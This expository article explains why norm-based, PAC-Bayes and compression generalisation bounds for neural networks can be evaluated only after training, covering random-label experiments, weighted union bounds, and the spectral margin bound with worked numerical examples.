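# Norm-based, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds on neural network generalisation, and why they are computed only after training

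## What does a generalisation bound promise, and when is it vacuous?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how often a trained model will err on new data, based only on the data used to train the model. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. A modern neural network can have far more adjustable weights than training examples, and the classical theorems typically cap such a network's error rate at some figure above 100%. A bound that high is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have since developed three families of bounds that aim to do better. Norm-based bounds measure the size of the network's weights, PAC-Bayes bounds measure the network's distance from a probability distribution chosen in advance, and compression bounds measure the length of the network's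 shortest known description. All three can be proved before any data is seen, but their values can be computed only after training because each formula includes a quantity measured on the trained network.

Take image classification. The theory assumes some unknown probability distribution over pairs of an image and its correct label, and n training pairs that come from it independently of one another. The *population risk* of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh pair from the same distribution. Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows the distribution. The *training error*, or empirical risk, is the fraction of the n training pairs that the classifier gets wrong. The *generalisation gap* is the population risk minus the training error, and a bound limits it by adding a *complexity term* that covers overfitting:

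population risk ≤ training error + complexity term, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The user chooses a small confidence parameter δ, which limits the probability that the inequality fails over random draws of the training data. If δ is 0.01, the inequality would fail, on average, for at most one of a hundred fresh training sets. The data doesn't show whether the inequality fails for the set at hand.

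In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call independence a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Neighbouring frames of a video and neighbouring words of a text violate it. The guarantee also no longer holds if the network is used on a different population from the one that supplied its training data.

### A bound from counting

Suppose first that someone fixes a classifier before looking at any data. The classifier then errs on each training pair independently, with probability equal to the population risk, and the training error is the fraction of the n pairs it gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the population risk exceeds the training error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.006 with probability at least 99%.

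A trained network does not qualify for this treatment, since training picked it for its success on these very examples. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, the odds are better than even that somebody gets ten heads, and it would be a mistake to conclude that this person's coin is biased. The standard remedy is *uniform convergence*, a guarantee that training error and population risk are close for every candidate at once. Let H be the class of all models that training could return, and |H| their number. The chance that at least one of them has a gap of ε or more is no greater than the sum of the individual chances (this step is the union bound), so it is at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Set that expression equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

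generalisation gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the two-sided version, which also limits how far the population risk can fall below the training error and has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to identify one member, so Zhao interprets it as a description cost.

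Computers store weights as finite strings of bits, so a real network always belongs to a finite class and the formula applies. A network with one million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) adds 4.6. For 60,000 training examples, as in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the complexity term is √(22.2 million / 120,000), or about 13.6, which is well above 1, the highest possible error rate.

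Changing the confidence level makes no visible difference here, since even a δ of one in a billion would add only 21 to the 22.2 million. With more data, the term drops below 1 only beyond 11 million examples and reaches 0.1 at about 1.1 billion. With the original 60,000 examples, getting the term down to 0.1 would mean shrinking the class until each model fits in about 1,700 bits, which is 54 weights. For models with zero training error, the term can be replaced by (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root. This is smaller only when the ratio is small, and in this example it is about 370.

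A bound is *vacuous* if it is true but no better than what one knows without it. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) puts the threshold at the largest value the loss can take, which for an error rate is 100%. Random guessing is a stricter threshold. With ten equally common classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a bound of 93% is no evidence that the network has learned anything. A bound can also be loose without being vacuous. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports bounds of 16–22% on a two-class version of MNIST for networks with random noise in their weights. The networks' error on held-out data was around 3%, so the bounds were more than five times too high, but they were still below the error rate of random guessing, which is about 50%.

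### Counting behaviours instead of weights

Many settings of the weights produce the same predictions, so there is no need to count each setting separately. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of threshold rules on a line, "positive if x is less than a". There are infinitely many such rules, one for each real number a, but a learner needs only a modest number of examples to find a good one, because the rules can label n distinct points in only n + 1 ways.

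The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension turns this observation into a general measure. A class *shatters* a set of points if its members can produce every possible assignment of two labels to them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points in general position but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. Once n exceeds the VC dimension k, the class can label n points in at most (en/k)^k ways, far fewer than 2^n for large n. This count replaces |H| in the bound and gives a complexity term of order √(k ln(n/k)/n). The VC dimension need not follow the number of parameters, since the sign of sin(ax) has a single parameter a and infinite VC dimension. In neural networks, however, the two do rise together. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey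 and colleagues, 2017) covers networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. With W weights in L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log W, and some networks come within a constant factor of W·L·log(W/L). According to Dziugaite and Roy, 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous on MNIST. Each of an image's 784 pixels feeds all 72 units, so this layer alone has about 56,000 weights, nearly as many as there are training images. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) also describes VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous.

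The VC dimension assumes the worst possible placement of the points, whereas Rademacher complexity uses inputs from the actual distribution. Each training input gets a label of +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin, and we search the class for the model whose predictions best agree with these labels. Agreement is the average of label times prediction, so a perfect fit scores 1 and a model fixed beforehand scores about 0. The Rademacher complexity is the best score averaged over many rounds of tossing. For two-class models, the generalisation gap is at most this complexity plus a sampling term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), so a class that cannot fit random labels has little room to overfit. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size and swaps examples between the two at random, with the coin tosses recording the swaps. If a class can fit any labelling, its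 complexity is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### The random-label experiments

By 2016 theorists knew that large networks could in principle represent arbitrary labellings, but many hoped that training would never find the weights to do so. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples, and it might have reached only a small, well-behaved part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every training label with a random one, without changing the architecture, the optimiser or its settings. They used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1.28 million in a thousand. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large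 weights) switched off.

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
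| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. As more of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomised, training error stayed at zero while test error climbed steadily towards 90%. Even with two regularisers on, the ImageNet network memorised 91% of its random labels.

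With random labels on ten classes, every classifier has a population risk of 90%, yet the small Inception network had a training error of zero. A valid bound has to cover this case, so its complexity term must be at least 0.9. The classical measures have the same value when the true labels are restored, because VC dimension depends only on the architecture, and Rademacher complexity only on the architecture and the images. The bound for the network trained on true labels is therefore also at least 0.9, no better than guessing, although that network errs on only 14% of test images. The same argument applies to any measure that gives all networks of an architecture the same value, however tight the proof. Counting only the networks that SGD can reach does not help, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, because SGD reached networks that had memorised random labels. Such measures also miss differences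 between architectures that matter in practice. On true labels, the fully connected networks in the table have a gap of almost 50 points and the small Inception network has one of 14, although all of them have between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters.

A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d coordinates each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and sets the threshold of one hidden unit just below each projected point. The lowest point then activates only the first unit, the next point activates the first two, and so on. The output weights can therefore be found from a triangular system of equations, and this system always has a solution. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped as in the experiments, the network needs about 102,000 weights, compared with 1.65 million in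 the small Inception network.

None of this contradicts the theorems, whose conditions large networks fail to meet in any useful way. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that generalisation never needed rethinking, because some decades-old bounds pass the random-label test. The simplest changes one step of the counting argument. The union bound lets us divide δ unequally among the models, provided we fix the shares before seeing the data and they sum to no more than δ. If model h receives the share δ·P(h), then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the formula. Equal shares recover the old bound. With unequal shares, a model with a large share has a small complexity term even in an enormous class, and a network that memorised noise can get a worse bound than one that learned from true labels.

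### Margins, and what replaces the parameter count

Several newer bounds also count training errors more strictly, using how decisively the network classifies each example. A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest. Its *margin* on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The *margin loss* at level γ is the fraction of examples with a margin of γ or less. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary error rate, with ties counted as errors. Proofs often use a smoother version called the *ramp loss*, which is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above γ, and falls in a straight line in between. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) shows that the average ramp loss is never smaller than the error rate, so any upper bound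 on it also applies to the error rate.

Margins are useful because an example with a positive margin keeps its correct label when the scores change slightly. If every score changes by less than γ/2, the margin changes by less than γ, so an example with margin γ is still classified correctly. One can therefore adjust the weights a little, or store them less precisely, without changing the predictions on such examples. However, multiplying the weights of the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, so a bound has to measure the margin relative to the size of the weights.

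Three quantities replace the parameter count in these bounds. Norm-based bounds use a *norm* of the weight matrices, a single number that measures their size. PAC-Bayes bounds start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over networks that does not depend on the data in the bound. They use the distance from this prior to a second distribution, typically centred on the trained network. Compression bounds use *code length*, the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code fixed beforehand. All three quantities depend on the trained network, so they can differ between two networks of the same architecture, one trained on true labels and the other on random labels. This dependence also makes the bounds a posteriori, meaning that they can be computed only after training.

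## Why does a guarantee proved before training get its number only afterwards?

The theorem behind an a posteriori bound covers every network that training could return, and its proof needs no data. The formula gives a number only after training has returned a network and the user has measured it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds whichever network training returns, but its size depends on that network.

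Wilson's recipe for a compression bound is to train a model with any optimiser, measure its training error and the size of the stored file, and put the two measurements into a formula. The formula exists before training, but the bound can't be calculated until the trained model has been measured.

### One inequality for all models at once

All three families rely on the union bound with unequal shares of δ. Before seeing the data, the user gives each model h on a list, which may be infinitely long, a weight P(h), and the weights must sum to at most 1. Each model then has its own allowance for the gap:

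ε(h) = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list stays within its allowance on the same training set. Because the inequality holds for the whole list, it holds for whichever model training selects, even if that choice depends on the data. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) uses this *weighted union bound* to handle infinite lists, where the shares cannot be equal but can be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

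The choice of shares can greatly change the size of the bound. For the network with a million 32-bit weights and 60,000 training examples, equal shares gave a complexity term of 13.6. If the user had happened to give the trained network a share of 2 to the power −1,000, the term would be 0.076. But at most 2 to the power 1,000 networks, out of 2 to the power 32,000,000, can have a share that large, so the user has to guess roughly which network training will produce.

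The bound holds even if the prior is a wrong guess. Wilson points out that the prior need not describe how the data arose, and that the training procedure need not use it. A prior that doesn't match the models training tends to produce only makes the bound loose. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the bound can be even looser than if every model had equal weight, when the only models that fit the data have below-average weights.

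Compression bounds apply this inequality directly. A model with a description of b bits gets a share of 2^−b, and these shares sum to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to continuous distributions by replacing ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence, which has the same value when the posterior puts all its probability on one model h from the list. Norm-based bounds need an extra step, because their basic theorems cover only networks whose norm is below a fixed cap.

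### From a fixed cap to the learned norm

A typical theorem of this kind starts with a cap B, chosen before the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network whose norm is at most B satisfies

generalisation gap ≤ cB/√n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where c collects the constants of the particular theorem. A user who chose B = 5 and then trained a network of norm 8 has no guarantee at all. Choosing B = 1,000 to be safe means paying for a norm of 1,000 even if the network turns out to have a norm of 8.

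The way out is to prove the theorem for every cap j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and to allow the jth version a failure probability of only δ/(j(j+1)). Since 1/(j(j+1)) equals 1/j − 1/(j+1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum over all j, and the total is exactly δ. All the versions therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, the user measures the norm, written ‖h‖, and looks up the smallest cap that covers it. That cap is at most ‖h‖ + 1, so

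generalisation gap ≤ c(‖h‖ + 1)/√n + √( (ln(1/δ) + ln((‖h‖ + 1)(‖h‖ + 2))) / (2n) ).

The learned norm has replaced the cap in the formula. Golikov presents this step as the move from an a priori to an a posteriori bound, following the proof in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*.

Measuring the norm after training loosens the bound very little. The table gives the second term, which accounts for confidence, for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01. If a bound involves several norms, each has its own grid, and the divisors j(j+1) are multiplied together.

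| What the user looks up after training | Confidence term |
|---|---|
| Nothing (cap fixed before the data) | 0.0062 |
| One norm, at grid point 10 | 0.0088 |
| One norm, at grid point 1,000,000 | 0.016 |
| Ten norms, each at grid point 10 | 0.021 |
| A hundred norms, each at grid point 10 | 0.063 |

Raising the norm from 10 to a million adds less than one percentage point to this term, but it makes the first term, cB/√n, 100,000 times larger. The difficulty with computing the bound late is therefore the norm itself, which nobody knows before training.

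Rounding up to the next cap can matter more than the confidence term if the bound multiplies the norms of many layers. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with a spectral norm just above 2. With caps at whole numbers, every norm rounds up to 3, and the product of the norms grows by a factor of about 58. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* avoids this by spacing the caps 1/L apart for a network of L layers. Each norm then rounds up to 2.1, and the product grows by a factor of only 1.6. Each norm now falls under the 21st cap instead of the 3rd, which raises the confidence term from 0.016 to 0.023.

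The same proof uses a grid of margin levels γ, halving both γ and its share of δ at each step. The user can therefore try many margin levels after training and keep the one that gives the lowest bound.

*A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks* (E, Ma and Wang, 2019) replaces a cap on the norm with the learned norm for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The norm sums the products of the weights along all paths through the network. This replacement adds 1 to the learned norm, adds 1 to a factor that would otherwise be about 23 for images of 784 pixels, and changes ln(4/δ) to ln(7/δ).

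### Why the measurement has to wait

The size of the weights depends on the labels, the optimiser and when training stops. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* reports that when AlexNet, an image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Even someone who knew the architecture and the data would need to know the stopping time to predict that product.

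In *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks*, Golikov (2024) points out that bounds in all three families depend on the trained network, and proposes an exception for networks that are almost linear. Norm-based bounds and several PAC-Bayes bounds need the size of the learned weights or their distance from the initial ones. Compression bounds need the size of the network after compression, so they are small only if training finds compressible networks. Golikov knows of no solid explanation for why it should. Wilson considers the preference of large networks for compressible solutions well supported by experiments, but also calls the reason for it an open question. This observed preference can make a small value likely, but the user still can't know the value before training.

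A single bound for the whole class of networks would not require measuring the trained network, but the random-label experiments rule out a useful one. Golikov adds in the lecture notes that this holds even when the training set has true labels, because a large network trained on those examples plus a much larger set with random labels can fit them all and still do no better than guessing on new data. A smaller bound has to use some property that differs between this network and a normally trained one, so it requires measuring the network after training.

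### What the user must choose before seeing the data

In each family of bounds, the user makes one choice before seeing the data, and training determines the rest. The user can safely leave some choices until after training because the theorem already covers all the options.

| Family | Must be fixed before the data | Known only after training | May be chosen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | The grid of caps and its shares of δ, and any reference weights from which the bound measures distance | The norms of the weight matrices and the margins | The margin level γ |
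| PAC-Bayes | The prior | The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior | The posterior |
| Compression | The code | The code length | How coarsely to store the weights, if the code allows for it |

All three families of bounds also need the training error. Reference weights may include the network's random initial weights, because these do not depend on the data.

Choosing the prior after training can produce a false guarantee. The small Inception network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels had no training errors and a population risk of 90%. Suppose someone chooses a prior after training that gives this network a weight of 1. Then ln(1/P(h)) is zero, and with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 the formula bounds the population risk at 0.7%. The proof fails because a different training set would have led to a different network, which would also have been given a weight of 1. Across all the training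 sets that might have been drawn, the weights sum to far more than 1, so the union bound no longer limits the probability of failure to δ.

A compression bound fails in the same way if the code is chosen after training. The code can then represent the trained network with the single digit 1, but the decoder has to contain all the weights, and the code length doesn't include those bits.

The effect on the bound is smaller with a grid of norms. Someone who measures a norm of 10 and then applies the fixed-cap theorem for B = 10 with the whole of δ gets a confidence term of 0.0062 instead of 0.0088. The bound hardly changes, but the proof no longer supports the stated confidence of 99%. If the grid has ten caps and the bound for each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10%.

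The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but a user can fit it to a separate set of examples. Those examples then do not count towards n, the sample size in the bound.

### The terms come from finite element analysis

E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, took the terms "a priori" and "a posteriori" from finite element analysis. Engineers use this method to solve differential equations, for instance to find the stress in a bridge, by dividing the object into a mesh of small cells and computing an approximate solution on it. Let f* be the true solution and f̂ the computed one. The two kinds of error estimate usually have the forms

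a priori: error ≤ C·n^(−α)·‖f*‖  
a posteriori: error ≤ C·n^(−β)·‖f̂‖.

In machine learning, f* is the target function that produces the labels, f̂ is the trained network and n is the number of examples. E and colleagues write in their paper on residual networks that in finite element analysis, a priori estimates appeared much earlier and are still more common than a posteriori ones, whereas machine learning has mostly produced a posteriori bounds.

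One a priori estimate for residual networks starts from an a posteriori bound and removes the learned norm from it. Training must minimise the training loss plus a penalty proportional to the network's norm, with the penalty large enough to cover the bound's complexity term. The population risk of the learned network is then at most its penalised loss, apart from small terms. If the target has a finite norm ‖f*‖, some residual network approximates it well and has a norm of at most 12‖f*‖. The learned network minimises the penalised loss, so its penalised loss is at most that of this second network, which depends only on the target. The resulting estimate falls as 1/√n and does not get worse as the network becomes deeper or wider. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which gradient descent on a deep network does not guarantee.

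Nobody can evaluate such an estimate in practice, because the target is unknown. E, Ma and colleagues (2020) warn in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* that substituting the trained network for the target would not give a rigorous bound, and that the estimates would not be tight even with the exact norms. For example, suppose the label is the brightness of one pixel out of 784, which is a function of norm 1. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and the smallest penalty that the residual-network theorem allows, the estimate is about 5.2, for a loss that cannot exceed 1. With six million examples it would be about 0.52.

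A priori estimates are more useful for comparing methods. For two-layer networks, E, Ma and Wu proved a rate that does not depend on the number of input coordinates. They also measured how fast the error falls with the number of training examples, n, when the target is a single ReLU unit. If the error falls as n^(−β), a larger β means faster learning. They compared the network with kernel ridge regression, which in effect fixes the hidden units in advance and fits only the output weights.

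| Input coordinates | β, two-layer network | β, kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.14 |

The theory had predicted this contrast, since the target has norm 1 for the network and infinite norm for the kernel method. No one could have predicted it from an a posteriori bound, which has no value until a model is trained. Such a bound also limits only the generalisation gap, so it doesn't show whether any network with a small norm can fit the target.

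An a posteriori bound gives a number for one particular network. In 2018 E and colleagues cited values of around 100,000 for the best such bounds on real two-layer networks, and the 2020 review called these bounds almost always vacuous. That judgement fits the norm-based bounds it was about, but Dziugaite and Roy had already obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds in 2017. Finite element engineers also use a posteriori estimates to decide where to refine the mesh before solving the equation again. The 2020 review found little similar work in machine learning, though Dziugaite and Roy come fairly close by adjusting the distribution over networks to lower the bound.

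Golikov uses a slightly different definition, calling a bound a priori if it does not depend on the trained network and so lets one estimate the generalisation gap before training. The estimates of E and colleagues do not depend on the trained network, but they do depend on the unknown target, so they cannot provide the advance estimate that someone planning a training run needs.

### Planning a training run without the number

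Before training, an engineer would like to know how large a network to build and how many examples to collect. A compression bound seems well suited to the second question. If the trained network will take up b bits, then keeping the complexity term below ε requires

n ≥ (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

The value of b comes from the trained and compressed network, and the bound depends heavily on it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) considers a network with 90% accuracy on the ImageNet training set and 70% on test data, and notes that compressing it to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size achieved in the paper, would give a sharp bound. In the weighted union bound with 1.28 million examples, 30 KiB gives a complexity term of 0.26 and limits the error rate to 36%, not far above the 30% measured on test data. At 300 KiB the term is 0.82 and the limit is 92%. Beyond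 about 365 KiB the limit exceeds 100%. A million uncompressed 32-bit weights take up about 3,900 KiB.

The same uncertainty applies to the amount of data needed. To bring the complexity term down to 0.1, the engineer would need 8.5 million examples if the network compresses to 30 KiB and 85 million if it compresses to 300 KiB. A small trial run doesn't resolve this, because a network trained on more data may compress to a different size. To choose between two architectures by their bounds, the engineer has to train and compress both, and either bound may still be vacuous.

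## How do weight norms bound a network's error?

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple function, usually ReLU, to every number in the result. Norm-based bounds use the norms of these matrices to cap how much they can enlarge a difference between two inputs. If the matrices cannot enlarge it much compared with the margins, a fairly short list of networks can approximate the infinitely many that training might return, and the counting argument applies to that list.

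### Four norms of one matrix

The matrix A with rows (2, 2) and (2, −1) turns the input (2, 1) into (6, 3), which is three times as long, and (1, −2) into (−2, 4), which is twice as long. These two inputs are at right angles, and A stretches every other input by a factor between 2 and 3. The factors 3 and 2 are the *singular values* of A. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which is 2 for A.

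| Norm | How to compute it | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | The largest singular value | 3 |
| Frobenius | The square root of the sum of the squared entries | √13, or 3.61 |
| (2,1) | The sum of the lengths of the rows | √8 + √5, or 5.06 |
| Schatten, with index p | Raise the singular values to the power p, add them, and take the pth root | 5 for p = 1 |

Each row holds the weights that lead into one unit, so the (2,1) norm adds up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The Schatten norm equals the Frobenius norm at p = 2 and approaches the spectral norm as p grows. For small p, leaving out the final root is more useful. The sum of the pth powers of the singular values is 13 at p = 2 and 5 at p = 1, and it approaches the rank as p goes to 0.

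The norms of a wide layer can differ greatly. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, has a spectral norm of 1, a Frobenius norm of about 32 and a (2,1) norm of 1,000.

### How far the output can move

Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart. The first weight matrix, with spectral norm s₁, maps them to points at most s₁·d apart, and ReLU never increases a distance. Each later layer multiplies this bound by its own spectral norm, so the outputs of a network with L layers are at most s₁·s₂⋯s_L·d apart.

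In a five-layer network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is 1 if each norm is 1, 32 if each is 2, and 243 if each is 3. The complexity term of the spectral bound below is proportional to this product and falls roughly as 1/√n. At a fixed margin, getting the same bound therefore takes about 1,000 times as many examples with norms of 2 as with norms of 1, and about 59,000 times as many with norms of 3.

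The product of spectral norms describes the worst case, in which each layer's input lies along the direction that layer stretches most. If all five layers equal the matrix A and there is no ReLU, an input along (2, 1) grows by a factor of 243, but an input along (1, −2) grows by a factor of only 32. The product would still be 243 even if all the data lay along (1, −2).

The bound also has to divide the product by the margin because, as *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out, rescaling the weights changes their norm but not the number of errors. A large product doesn't make the bound large if the margins are large too. The bound becomes loose when the matrices stretch the data less than they could, as in the second case above, where the scores are 7.6 times smaller than the product permits.

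In the AlexNet experiment on CIFAR-10, the product kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin fell during training. Raw margins were also a poor guide to the difficulty of the task, because they looked much the same for true and random labels. Margins were clearly smaller for random labels only after they were divided by the complexity measure in the next theorem.

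### The spectral margin bound

The theorem in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* uses two norms for each layer. Let A_i be the weight matrix of layer i and s_i its spectral norm. Let M_i be a reference matrix that the user fixes before seeing the data, and b_i the (2,1) norm of the difference A_i − M_i. The *spectral complexity* of the network is

R = (s₁·s₂⋯s_L) · ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

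For ReLU networks, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting of the weights and every margin level γ above 0 satisfy

population risk ≤ margin loss at level γ + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the n training inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖/n is B/√n. W is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input as a layer, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Other activation functions multiply the bound by one more factor per layer, which is the largest factor by which the function can increase the distance between two points.

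The second part of R depends on how widely each layer's weights are spread. When the reference matrix is zero, b_i/s_i is 1 for a matrix with a single non-zero row, 1.7 for A, and 1,000 for the identity matrix of width 1,000. If the ratio is the same in every layer, the second part equals that ratio times L^(3/2). Zero is a reasonable reference for AlexNet. For a residual network, the identity is better because each layer only adds a correction to its input.

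### The proof, layer by layer

For a class of networks with fixed caps on the norms, the population risk is at most the average ramp loss on the training data, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the class, plus 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The hard part is bounding the Rademacher complexity of an infinite class, which the proof does with *covers*. A cover at scale ε is a finite list of networks such that every network in the class has outputs on the training inputs within a total distance ε of those of some network on the list. The *covering number* is the length of the shortest such list.

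The first step covers a single layer with d inputs and m outputs. Any weight matrix is a sum of matrices with one non-zero entry each. The layer's outputs on the training data are therefore a weighted average of simple building blocks, one for each combination of an input, an output and a sign, which makes 2dm blocks. Now draw k blocks at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and take the plain average. The expected squared error is at most b²‖X‖²/k, so at least one draw does that well. With k = b²‖X‖²/ε² the error is at most ε, and there are no more than (2dm)^k possible draws. This argument, known as Maurey's lemma, gives

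ln(covering number) ≤ (b²‖X‖²/ε²) · ln(2dm).

The size of the matrix appears only inside the logarithm. A layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs has 614,656 weights. If b is 5 and the permitted error is a tenth of ‖X‖, then k is 2,500 and the right-hand side is about 35,000.

Next, the proof follows the errors through the network. If the approximate input to layer i is off by e, the layer's matrix turns this into an error of at most s_i·e. Replacing the matrix by one from the list adds ε_i. Every later layer can then multiply the error by its own spectral norm. In a five-layer network, an error made in the first layer can grow by a factor of 16 if the norms are 2 and by 81 if they are 3. The first layer's list must be finer by the same factor, and because its logarithm grows as 1/ε², that logarithm becomes 256 or 6,561 times larger. Earlier layers add to the cost in a similar way, since they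 can enlarge the data on which a later layer acts. A list for the whole network needs one entry for every combination of entries for the layers, so the logarithms add up. Dividing the permitted error among the layers in the best proportions gives

ln(covering number) ≤ ‖X‖²·R²·ln(2W²)/ε².

The last step uses *Dudley's entropy integral* to convert covering numbers back into Rademacher complexity. It starts from a very coarse cover and refines it repeatedly, halving ε each time. The correction from one cover to the next can take only finitely many values, and their best agreement with random labels grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Adding these contributions amounts to integrating √ln(covering number) over ε. The integrand is proportional to 1/ε, so the integral contributes only a logarithmic factor. The margin γ enters because the ramp loss changes by at most 2/γ times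 the change in the scores. The resulting complexity is of order ‖X‖·R/(γn), and the grid of caps then replaces the fixed caps with the measured norms.

The hidden constants are large. For fixed caps, the paper's appendix gives a main term of 72·ln(2W)·ln(n)·‖X‖·R/(γn). For a five-layer network with 60,000 inputs of length 1, a W of 784 and reference matrices of zero, the ratios b_i/s_i are at least 1, and no margin can exceed √2 times the product of the spectral norms. Even with the most favourable values of these quantities, the term is about 188, and it drops below 1 only at around nine billion examples. The proof uses simple formulas rather than tight constants, but more careful choices in its last step only reduce the 188 to about 8, so the bound is vacuous for a network of this depth and a dataset of this size, whatever the weights are.

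### How the bounds grow with depth

Two years earlier, in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) had bounded the Rademacher complexity in terms of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Their proof *peels* off one layer at a time, showing that the complexity of a network with L layers is at most 2 times the last layer's norm times the complexity of a network with L − 1 layers. The 2 comes from removing the ReLU, and repeating the step through the whole network gives a factor of 2^(L−1). The bound does not depend on the layers' width, so it covers even infinitely wide networks. The product is also a natural measure for ReLU networks, because multiplying one layer by a positive c and dividing the next by c changes neither the network's function nor the product. Neyshabur and colleagues also proved that if the total size of all the weights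 is capped instead, any such bound must grow exponentially with depth.

*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) removed the factor 2^(L−1) when each layer has its own cap. Its proof peels off the layers inside an exponential function and takes the logarithm at the end. The logarithm turns the accumulated 2^L into a multiple of L, and tuning a free parameter reduces this to √L. The proof requires an activation function like ReLU, for which doubling the input doubles the output. The table compares the explicit depth factors.

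| Bound | Norm multiplied across layers | Depth factor | 5 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Frobenius | 2^(L−1) | 16 | 524,288 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius | √(2L·ln 2) + 1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Spectral margin bound | Spectral | at least L^(3/2) with zero reference | 11 | 89 | 354 |

The second row has small factors but a larger product. For five copies of A, the spectral product is 243 and the Frobenius product is 609. For five identity matrices of width 1,000, the spectral product is 1 and the Frobenius product is about 32 million.

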